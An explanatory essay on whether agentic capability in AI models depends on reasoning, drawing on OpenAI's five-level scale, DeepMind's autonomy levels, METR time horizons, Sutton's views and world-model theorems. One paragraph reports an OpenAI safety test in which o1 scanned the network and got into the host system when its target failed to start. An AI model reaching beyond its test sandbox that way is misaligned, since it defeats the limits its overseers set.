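# Does agentic capability in AI depend on reasoning capability?

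## Reasoning models, agents and OpenAI's five levels

Researchers look for both reasoning and agency in large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT. Reasoning means reaching correct conclusions on hard problems. Agency means carrying out a task through many successive actions, such as searching files, running programs and filling in forms, and responding to the results. In 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, drew up a scale of AI progress that puts "reasoners" one level below "agents", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that reaching the first would soon lead to the second. Forecasts of how soon AI systems will work for long stretches without supervision depend on whether he is right.

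### From base model to reasoning model

Every language model starts out as a base model. In a stage called pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The base model learns many facts and techniques this way, but it only continues text. Given an exam question, it may produce the answer or more exam questions, since exam questions usually come in lists. Developers then train the base model on instructions and conversations to turn it into a chatbot.

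Explicit thinking, the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts, gives it more room to work through a problem than answering at once. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then add the results. At first, people got models to do this simply by asking in the prompt. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who surveyed research on reasoning in agents, count such prompting among the techniques that markedly improved results in mathematics and programming.

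Reasoning capability here means how well a model reaches correct conclusions on hard problems when the question contains everything it needs. Explicit thinking is one way of using that capability, but a model may solve a hard problem without any written working, or write pages of working and still get the answer wrong.

A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to think explicitly and at length before answering. Most of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process adjusts it toward whatever earned a reward. The problems have to be checkable, like a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming exercise with automatic tests, so that a computer can assign rewards without anyone grading the thinking.

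DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-documented case. Its training used a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ. The method then computes how much better or worse each answer did than its group:

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

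Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct and earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts, including the thoughts, more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier version of the model. Liu and colleagues note that comparing attempts within the group removes the need for a separate network to estimate how good an answer is. The formula also implies that the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every advantage is then zero.

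In its basic form this training involves no acting. The model reads one question, thinks, and gives one answer.

### What turns a model into an agent

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result, and choosing again until the task ends. The same model can also be used as a chatbot. The model can only produce text, so software called a harness, or scaffold, does the rest. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, checks the output for a request to use one, carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model sees, and calls the model again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for coding.

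For example, an agent might have to fix an invoicing program that crashes whenever a customer has no postal address. The model requests a search for the word "address" in the program's repository, the folder that holds its code, and the harness returns forty matches in eleven files. The model opens the most likely file and finds a function written as if every customer had an address. It writes a small test that reproduces the crash and runs it to confirm. It edits the function, and the test passes. Then it runs all of the program's other tests, and one that used to pass now fails because the tax calculation reads the country from the address and now receives a blank. The model changes the tax calculation to use the billing country instead, runs all the tests again, and ends the task when they pass.

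Reasoning capability is most obviously needed here to find why the program crashes and why the repair broke the tax calculation. Someone could turn either problem into a reasoning test by pasting the relevant code into a single question.

The rest of the task is harder to pose that way. Each tool call has to match the format the harness expects, or it returns only an error message. By the fifteenth step, the model has to have kept track of which files it has changed and which explanations it has ruled out. It has to treat the failing tax test as a sign of its own mistake, though it could as easily blame an old bug in someone else's code. It also has to stop at the right time. Stopping after the first passing test would have left customers with the wrong tax, but if the model never stopped, it would end up rewriting code that was fine.

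Agentic capability is how well a model completes tasks that take many actions in an environment and involve using tools, tracking progress and recovering from errors. A trajectory is the full record of the model's thoughts, actions and results on one task.

Psychologists mostly treat these other abilities as separate from reasoning in people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, follows that tradition and lists ten cognitive faculties that evaluators should test one by one. Reasoning is one of them. Planning and holding back a premature response fall under "executive functions", and monitoring one's own thinking falls under "metacognition". But the list comes from research on human minds, and Burnell and colleagues accept that parts of it may not apply to machines. The list is a good reason to check whether these abilities are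 also separate in language models, but it isn't evidence that they are.

Liu and colleagues draw a line in a different place, between thought and action. Write *h* for everything the agent has seen and done so far, *z* for its next thought and *a* for its next action. Then

P(*z*, *a* | *h*) = P(*z* | *h*) × P(*a* | *h*, *z*)

In words, the chance of a given thought and action is the chance of the thought, given the history, times the chance of the action, given the history and the thought. Writing it this way usefully separates the thought from the action and shows where an experimenter could intervene, for instance by cutting the thought short. But it can't settle whether thinking and acting are separate abilities, because it is a rule of probability that holds for any agent, and usually a single network produces both the thought and the action.

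### How researchers test each ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. GPQA Diamond, a common benchmark for reasoning, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote them so that clever people outside the field would fail them even with a web search. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The model gets one question and gives one answer. The questions also require a lot of knowledge, so GPQA Diamond is not a pure test of reasoning.

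SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, much like the invoicing bug. The agent receives the repository as it stood before a human programmer fixed the problem, and its change has to pass tests that it never sees. In tau-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a rulebook and access to a database, and its score depends on whether the database ends up in the correct state. Most steps in tau-bench are easy for a good reasoner. The difficulty lies more in getting the needed facts from the customer and following the rulebook throughout. SWE-bench Verified requires far more hard reasoning, so a high score there reflects both reasoning and agentic ability.

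The harness, the software around a model, complicates the question further. Burnell and colleagues favor testing whole systems, including their tools, but admit an awkward result: a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

The measure that forecasters cite most is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

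P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

People often misread this number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because they can be solved independently.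 The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. That is a fair description of what sets agentic capability apart, but long tasks also tend to contain harder problems, and the time horizon does not separate agentic capability from the ability to solve those problems.

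Models have become too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures: the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Results were much weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon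 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### OpenAI's scale and Altman's remark

OpenAI presented its five levels to employees at a company meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg reported them on July 11, in a story that NDTV also ran as *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*. The short definitions below come from the company document that Bloomberg reproduced, as given in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. The longer explanations come from Bloomberg's story.

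| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at human level: basic problems, as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions, for several days at a time, on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

Level two nearly defines reasoning capability because it specifies "no tools". Level three adds taking actions over several days. Neither report gives a pass mark for any level or a reason for the order. The order isn't obvious, since many people run a shop or a building site for years without being able to solve doctorate-level problems. OpenAI's executives called the scale a work in progress. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the scale didn't mention artificial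 general intelligence (AGI), the company's stated goal.

Altman came closer to giving a reason that September, a week after OpenAI unveiled o1, its first reasoning model. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, he told an audience in San Francisco that o1 was taking the company to the beginning of level two. He said that step had taken a while, but the exciting thing about level two was that it "enables level three relatively quickly". By contrast, the article itself described reasoning as one path of progress and the effort by Salesforce and others to hand decisions to AI agents as another.

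It also described an incident in OpenAI's safety tests. Testers had asked o1 to break into some software, but the machine running that software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a way into the system that hosted the test, and got what it needed from there. So o1 could already act somewhat resourcefully when it had tools, though one episode can't show that its training in reasoning was the cause.

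OpenAI was still using the levels in January 2025, when Altman told Bloomberg he hoped they would give "more specific grounding" than arguing over whether a system is AGI (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). By 2026 the company mostly used other terms. Its president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). TechRadar reports that the company aims to have AI systems do a significant part of its research by March 2028, which sounds like level four. In November Altman and Brockman called for safeguards before each further step in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

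### Autonomy as a choice

Google DeepMind published its own scale eight months before OpenAI's. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they perform that well. A separate scale has six levels of autonomy, from "no AI", where a human does everything, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to "agent", where the AI is fully autonomous.

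Morris and colleagues hold that growing capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people use. They compare this to a driving instructor, who will want a pupil to steer even when the car can drive itself anywhere. Similarly, a company might have a clerk approve every payment even if its system could run the accounts alone. Autonomy in this sense is a decision about deployment, and it is easy to confuse with agentic capability, which is what the system can do.

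Their framework still ties autonomy to ability, however. It lists full autonomy as likely to succeed only with "exceptional" AGI or better, meaning a system at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. That puts agents near the top, whereas OpenAI puts them in the middle, below innovators. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of an agent, because several days of delegated work is a lower bar than full autonomy. The requirements also differ. Morris and colleagues call for breadth, and they add that the higher levels of autonomy may work well only if the system can recognize when to ask a human for help, an ability that a doctorate-level examination doesn't test.

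The order of OpenAI's levels therefore rests on a claim, unstated in the scale, about how much agents depend on reasoning. If a developer had a model that could solve on paper any problem a person with a doctorate could solve, how much work would remain to build a good agent? Could a rival build a good agent without first building such a model?

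## What it could mean for agency to depend on reasoning

Altman said that reasoners would enable agents "relatively quickly", Axios reported. He could have meant that developers must build a good reasoner before they can build a good agent, or only that a good reasoner makes the job easier. Others in the field reject both ideas. Some think reasoning and agency improve together because the same training produces both, and some think developers have to train each one separately. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks reasoning develops from acting. These views lead to different plans for building agents, and evidence for one often fits another just as well.

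### A prerequisite or a help

Reasoning is a prerequisite for agency if an AI system can't reach a given level of agency without it, however much work goes into developing agency. This can't sensibly be a claim about all agency, because a robot vacuum cleaner takes thousands of actions in a row and can't answer exam questions. It has to be about something like OpenAI's level three, which is several days of varied work on a user's behalf.

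People who say agency depends on reasoning often point to the failure of AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023. These programs called OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, and their creators hoped they would complete projects with many steps. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, GPT-4 could usually draw up a reasonable list of tasks and sometimes finished a few. But it would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it, and get more and more confused. Most people had abandoned both programs by the end of the year, and the article concludes that language models couldn't yet reason reliably over many steps.

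That may be right, but the symptoms aren't enough to tell. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing its first task and never moved on to the second. That looks more like a failure to keep track of progress, which is part of agentic capability, than a failure to solve a hard problem.

A clearer prerequisite comes one step earlier in a model's development, when the base model must be capable enough for reinforcement learning to teach it reasoning. According to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, this training seems to have become workable only with base models from about 2024 onward, because it needed a "capability floor". DeepSeek's training formula would explain the floor, since a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If training makes eight attempts at a time, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts fails all eight 99.2%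 of the time (0.999⁸), while a model that succeeds one time in five fails all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

The same arithmetic applies to agents. A model that almost never finds the cause of a crash will almost never earn a reward for repairing one, however carefully it tests its repairs. But a developer could work around this by running thousands of attempts, starting with easier bugs, rewarding partial progress, or showing the model how human programmers did it. So some abilities that look like prerequisites may instead be enablers, which make another ability easier or quicker to gain but aren't strictly necessary for it.

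In *The Second Half* (2025), the researcher Shunyu Yao makes the fullest argument that reasoning helps in this way. OpenAI once planned to turn the internet and the computer into a kind of game and train agents on it by reinforcement learning. It succeeded with the video game Dota and with robotic hands, but never came close to an agent that could use a computer, and agents trained in one domain didn't work in another. (Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI then, also thinks it tried agents too early.) Yao ran into the same problem in 2019 with text adventure games. An agent built on GPT-2, an early language model, needed millions of practice steps to improve at one game, and what it learned didn't carry over to the next.

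People do far better at a game they have never seen, which Yao attributes to their ability to think as well as choose commands. A player can think that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, that a locked chest might contain one, and that they should therefore start with the nearest chest.

Yao treats a thought as a strange kind of action, one that changes nothing in the outside world. According to classical theory, giving an agent such actions should be a terrible idea. Suppose one of two boxes contains a million dollars and the other is empty. Picking at random earns $500,000 on average, but if someone adds infinitely many empty boxes, the expected winnings fall to zero. Thoughts are like the added boxes, because an agent can think any sentence at any moment. Yao argues that pretraining on text has already taught the agent which thoughts are worth having, and that those thoughts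 are useful in new games too. He admits that he can't fully explain the effect.

### Thinking at length and reasoning well

Yao's argument is about explicit thinking. The thought about the locked chest would help an agent a great deal, even though a child could have it. So an agent may need to think without needing doctoral-level reasoning.

Conversely, a strong reasoner might act well without writing out any thoughts, because its network works out the next action directly. David Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought. They think systems could learn more efficient ones from experience, perhaps computing with continuous quantities instead of words.

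If an agent does just as well when an experiment stops it from writing down its thoughts, it didn't need the written thoughts on those tasks. But it may still have needed the reasoning capability that those thoughts normally express.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are also easy to confuse. Reasoning is necessary for agency if no good agent reasons badly, and sufficient if every good reasoner is already a good agent. A model that wins mathematics prizes but can't book a flight is therefore evidence only against sufficiency. Refuting necessity would take a good agent that reasons badly. Altman's remark falls somewhere between the two claims, since "relatively quickly" suggests that a developer with a good reasoner has some work left, but not much.

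### Two formulas for success

Suppose an agent reasons very well but often loses track of what it is doing. Whether its reasoning can make up for that depends on how the two abilities combine. Let *r* be the agent's reasoning capability, *a* its skill at the things specific to acting, such as tracking progress and knowing when to stop, and *b* the difficulty of the task. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, about 95% at 3 and about 12% at −2.

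In a compensatory model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other:

P(success) = σ(*r* + *a* − *b*)

In a conjunctive model it can't, because the task has a separate difficulty for each ability and the agent has to overcome both:

P(success) = σ(*r* − *b*₁) × σ(*a* − *b*₂)

Suppose an AI system reasons well but acts poorly, with *r* = 3 and *a* = −2, and all the difficulties are zero. Its developer can improve either its reasoning or its acting by two points.

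| Agent | *r* | *a* | Compensatory | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | −2 | 73% | 11% |
| Better at reasoning | 5 | −2 | 95% | 12% |
| Better at acting | 3 | 0 | 95% | 48% |

In the compensatory model, the developer can spend the money on either reasoning or acting, because success depends only on the sum of *r* and *a*. In the conjunctive model, spending it on reasoning barely helps, because without better acting even a perfect reasoner would succeed only σ(−2), or about 12%, of the time. The same improvement in acting more than quadruples the success rate.

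The conjunctive formula also gives "prerequisite" an exact meaning because, unlike the compensatory formula, it sets a minimum *r* for any given probability of success. To succeed with probability *p*, an agent needs both factors to be at least *p*, so *r* must be at least *b*₁ + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Even an agent that acts flawlessly needs *r* ≥ *b*₁ to succeed half the time and *r* ≥ *b*₁ + 2.2 to succeed 90% of the time.

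In real tasks, strength in one ability sometimes makes up for weakness in another, and sometimes doesn't. An agent that can't work out why an invoicing program crashes may still fix it by trying one edit after another until the test passes, so persistence and quick tests make up for weak reasoning. But even a clever diagnosis won't help if the agent stops at the first passing test. Researchers have fitted models that allow this kind of compensation, and models that don't, to benchmark scores to see which are more accurate.

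Neither formula describes how an agent gets its abilities. Reasoning could be an enabler under either if a higher *r* reduces the training needed to gain each point of *a*.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Greg Burnham offers two explanations in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that developers must improve separately. These abilities still rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all.

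AI has looked both specialized and general at different times. AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict text from the web were beating specialized programs at many language tasks.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), takes a view close to the deep one. He writes that AI's varied techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, reasoning and agency both depend on the predictor and needn't depend on each other. They would improve together even if neither helped the other.

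Some signs of broad improvement fit this picture. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game Epoch keeps secret, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on.

But a better predictor can't be the whole cause. Replying to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss, the standard measure of a predictor, doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

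Reinforcement learning might be the common cause of improvements in reasoning and agentic capability. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credits it with dramatic gains in both hard mathematics and agentic work such as software engineering in OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. But two abilities can share a training method and still be separate, for example if a developer had to train the model on mathematics problems to get one and on software tasks to get the other.

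In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI labs train models by having them rehearse particular tasks. A supply chain of companies builds environments where models practice navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, and Patel thinks the labs wouldn't pay for such rehearsals if their models could learn the skills on the job. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares paying doctors and other experts billions of dollars for worked examples to building the expert systems of an earlier era, when programmers wrote experts' knowledge directly into code.

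Patel also describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point that human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up special training for every small part of their job.

Patel considers the reply that even a model that could learn to use a browser on the job might as well learn it once, in training, instead of separately for every user. He accepts this for common tools but says most jobs need skills particular to one company. Burnham's reservation about this kind of evidence is that developers may be buying specialized data and finding that it improves other abilities as well. The purchases show that practice with browsers is worth the money, but they don't rule out that better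 reasoning would also have improved browser use.

Burnham thinks benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. He leans slightly toward the contingent one because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In August 2026 Epoch AI still listed the question as open. It raised the possibility that general capability largely reflects how long a text a model can reason over without losing coherence. That would make reasoning and agency harder to separate, since coherence helps with a long proof as much as with a long task.

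Reasoning can be necessary for agency even if it is separate from the other skills an agent needs. If tasks require all of these skills and developers have to train each one separately, agents will need good reasoning, but having it won't make the other skills easier to develop. Altman would then be right about the order of his levels but wrong about how quickly agents would follow reasoners.

### Acting first

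Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, reverses the dependence by defining intelligence in terms of goals. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he endorses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". He thinks language models have no goals of this kind, because they learn what a person did in some situation but not what would have happened if they had done it themselves.

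Sutton describes an agent with four parts. Its policy chooses actions. Its value function estimates how well things are going, and changes in that estimate correct the policy long before the final result is known. A chess player who captures a piece, for instance, expects to win and so learns at once that the capture was good. Perception gives the agent a sense of its current situation. A transition model predicts the results of possible actions, which the agent needs to plan. The agent learns this model by acting and seeing the results, so it has to act before it can reason about the world.

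Sutton's favorite evidence is how infants and animals learn. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is only "a small veneer" on top.

Patel objected with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. The example also fits the view that acting and reasoning are separate skills, since the hunters do long and difficult work using a method they couldn't have reasoned out themselves.

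Mathematics is a harder case for Sutton, because language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He answered that mathematics involves computing what follows from given assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the empirical world. This answer preserves his view but narrows it. Tests of reasoning capability are as self-contained as mathematics problems, so Sutton can accept that models get good at them without acting, but he doubts that this helps them much in the empirical world.

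Silver and Sutton add that a model trained on human thoughts will inherit human mistakes. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God. People got past those ideas by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect AI will have to do the same.

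One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof-checking system. They count this as learning from experience and cite DeepSeek's reinforcement learning as a similar success. By this broad standard, reasoning models have already learned by acting, though only in an environment where they receive a problem and a judgment of their answer.

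Yao and Sutton disagree most sharply about where a learner should start. In the interview, Patel argued, much as Yao does, that imitating text gives a model sensible first guesses, so that it gets some answers right and can be rewarded for them. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be about some truth, and that predicting text provides none. The capability floor calculation supports Patel's argument, since a model with no sensible first guesses would fail all eight attempts nearly every time. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but he objected that researchers who start there have always become locked into it.

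Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he agrees that high-level reasoning needs abstractions, but says an agent must find the right ones for its own world. He also says that no AI system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it. That claim is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari games. Javed's version is easier to defend. He says that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself. If he is right, nobody has yet built the kind of agent that would prove their view.

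### What to expect if each view is true

More than one of these views can be true at once. For example, reasoning might be a prerequisite up to the level of a competent office worker and only a help beyond that. Some findings fit nearly all of the views. If good reasoners are usually good agents, reasoning could be a prerequisite or an enabler, the two could have a common cause, or every developer could be investing in both. The table lists results that would better distinguish the views.

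| Evidence | Prerequisite | Enabler | Common cause | Separate skills | Agency first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Any agent above some level must be able to reason | Reasoning reduces the practice an agent needs | One kind of training yields both | An agent can act well without general reasoning | Learning to act well yields a model of the world to reason with |
| Scores across models | No good agents that reason badly | Better reasoners are usually better agents, with exceptions | Both rise together, whatever developers focus on | Scores diverge when developers invest unevenly | No models that reason well about the world but act badly |
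| Limiting an agent's thinking | Success falls on hard steps, if the model reasons in writing | Success falls most on unfamiliar tasks | No clear expectation | Little change on routine steps | Little change in agents that learned by acting |
| Training one ability | Reasoning training helps agents that reason too poorly for the task | Reasoning training makes later agent training cheaper | Training that raises the shared ability improves both | Neither improves the other | Agent training improves reasoning more than the reverse |
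| Historical order | Good reasoners come before good agents | Agents improve faster once good reasoners exist | Both improve at the same times | The order follows investment | Good agents come before good reasoners about the world |
| Agents' failures | Weak reasoners fail at hard inferences, even with good acting skills | Better reasoners need less training to stop making other mistakes | All kinds of failure decline together | Strong reasoners still lose track or stop too early | Agents mispredict what their actions will do |

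## Theoretical results on what acting well requires

No one has proved that an agent must reason to act well. Such a proof would apply to every future AI system, regardless of design. Theorists have proved narrower results about what a capable agent must know and how much a language model can compute before it has to write out intermediate steps.

### Capable agents contain a model of their world

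*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve many different goals, each with many steps, must have learned to predict its environment. The term "world model" can mean anything from a video generator to a learned simulator (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean a model that estimates, for every state of the environment and every action, how likely each possible next state is.

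The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, its chance has to be at least 90% of the best possible.

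Anyone who can see how this agent responds to different goals can then work out the probability *P* of any transition, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound on the model's error is 0.75 if the agent can only manage goals with two sub-goals, which is too loose to be useful. The bound falls to about 0.11 with 51 sub-goals and about 0.03 with 501. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible over 501 sub-goals must have a model accurate to within 0.1.

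The proof infers the model from how the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot must push the door ten times, and before it starts, it must bet on whether the door will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. It should choose "more than" if *r* is 2 and "at most" if *r* is 9. A perfect agent switches at *r* = 7, the median number of openings, so an observer can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. A hundred pushes would narrow the range to about one percentage point. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

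Real agents do well at some goals and fail completely at others, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues tested the method on such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe.

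Two of the same researchers, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, had already proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned what causes what. This takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. If a boiler's pressure and its gauge reading always move together, an agent can achieve any goal that involves them without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs to know once someone fits a faulty gauge.

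### Why a world model is not reasoning

These theorems show that agency requires knowledge, but not that it requires reasoning. Richens and colleagues state that they have shown only that the agent's behavior encodes a world model. The agent may never use that model to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every possible history would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could recover every probability from it, even though looking up an entry involves no reasoning.

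The theorem also doesn't show how the agent got its model. The agent could have learned it by acting, as Sutton thinks it must, or from text during pretraining. And the model doesn't necessarily help with problems that test reasoning capability. For example, a model of how often a door sticks wouldn't help the agent answer questions on a chemistry exam.

Still, no table could cover every program a coding agent might have to repair. The agent has to infer what an edit will do to code it has never seen, which takes some kind of reasoning, whether or not the agent writes it down. This is a good argument that agentic capability depends on reasoning, but it goes beyond the theorem, which covers an agent that is already competent in one fixed environment.

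### Acting without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation", that intelligent behavior doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model and a robot can look at it whenever it needs information. His robots at MIT ran on layers of simple reflexes. One of them, Herbert, collected empty soda cans. Its arm moved until the fingers were on either side of a can. The can then interrupted a beam of infrared light between the fingers, which made the hand close without needing a signal from the arm.

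Similarly, a model-free reinforcement learning agent learns which actions tend to earn rewards in which situations, without being trained to predict what will happen next. Richens and colleagues grant that model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks, which seems to support Brooks. But they also cite evidence that such agents learn world models anyway, and that some may plan.

Their second theorem supports Brooks in one case. If each goal is something the agent must achieve with its next action, the agent can act perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. To get through the sticky door in one try, a robot needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling, not whether pushing works 70% of the time or 20%. Herbert, which had only one job, had reflexes that were close to this case.

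OpenAI's level three, several days of varied work, is much further from it. An office agent can partly follow Brooks's advice, for example by listing the files in a folder instead of remembering them. But looking at a folder doesn't show what will happen if the agent deletes it. The agent could delete it to find out, which is fine if there is a backup. So how much prediction an agent needs depends partly on how easily it can undo its mistakes.

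### Computing by writing things down

Observing the world can also spare a language model from computing everything at once. Most language models are transformers, which produce each token (a word or part of a word) by passing their input through a fixed number of layers. For each token, a transformer can do many calculations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence, however long the problem is.

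Some problems seem to need more than that. Suppose a conjurer puts a ball under one of five cups, then rearranges the cups hundreds of times. The natural way to find the ball is to follow it through each rearrangement in turn. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows which problems a transformer can solve when it writes a given number of tokens before answering. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

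| Tokens written first | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve | Can't follow the cups |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most | Can't always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one pass, and perhaps more | Can follow the cups |
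| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Can find the route |

The "can't" entries depend on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. The "can" entries assume a slightly idealized transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly as the input gets longer.

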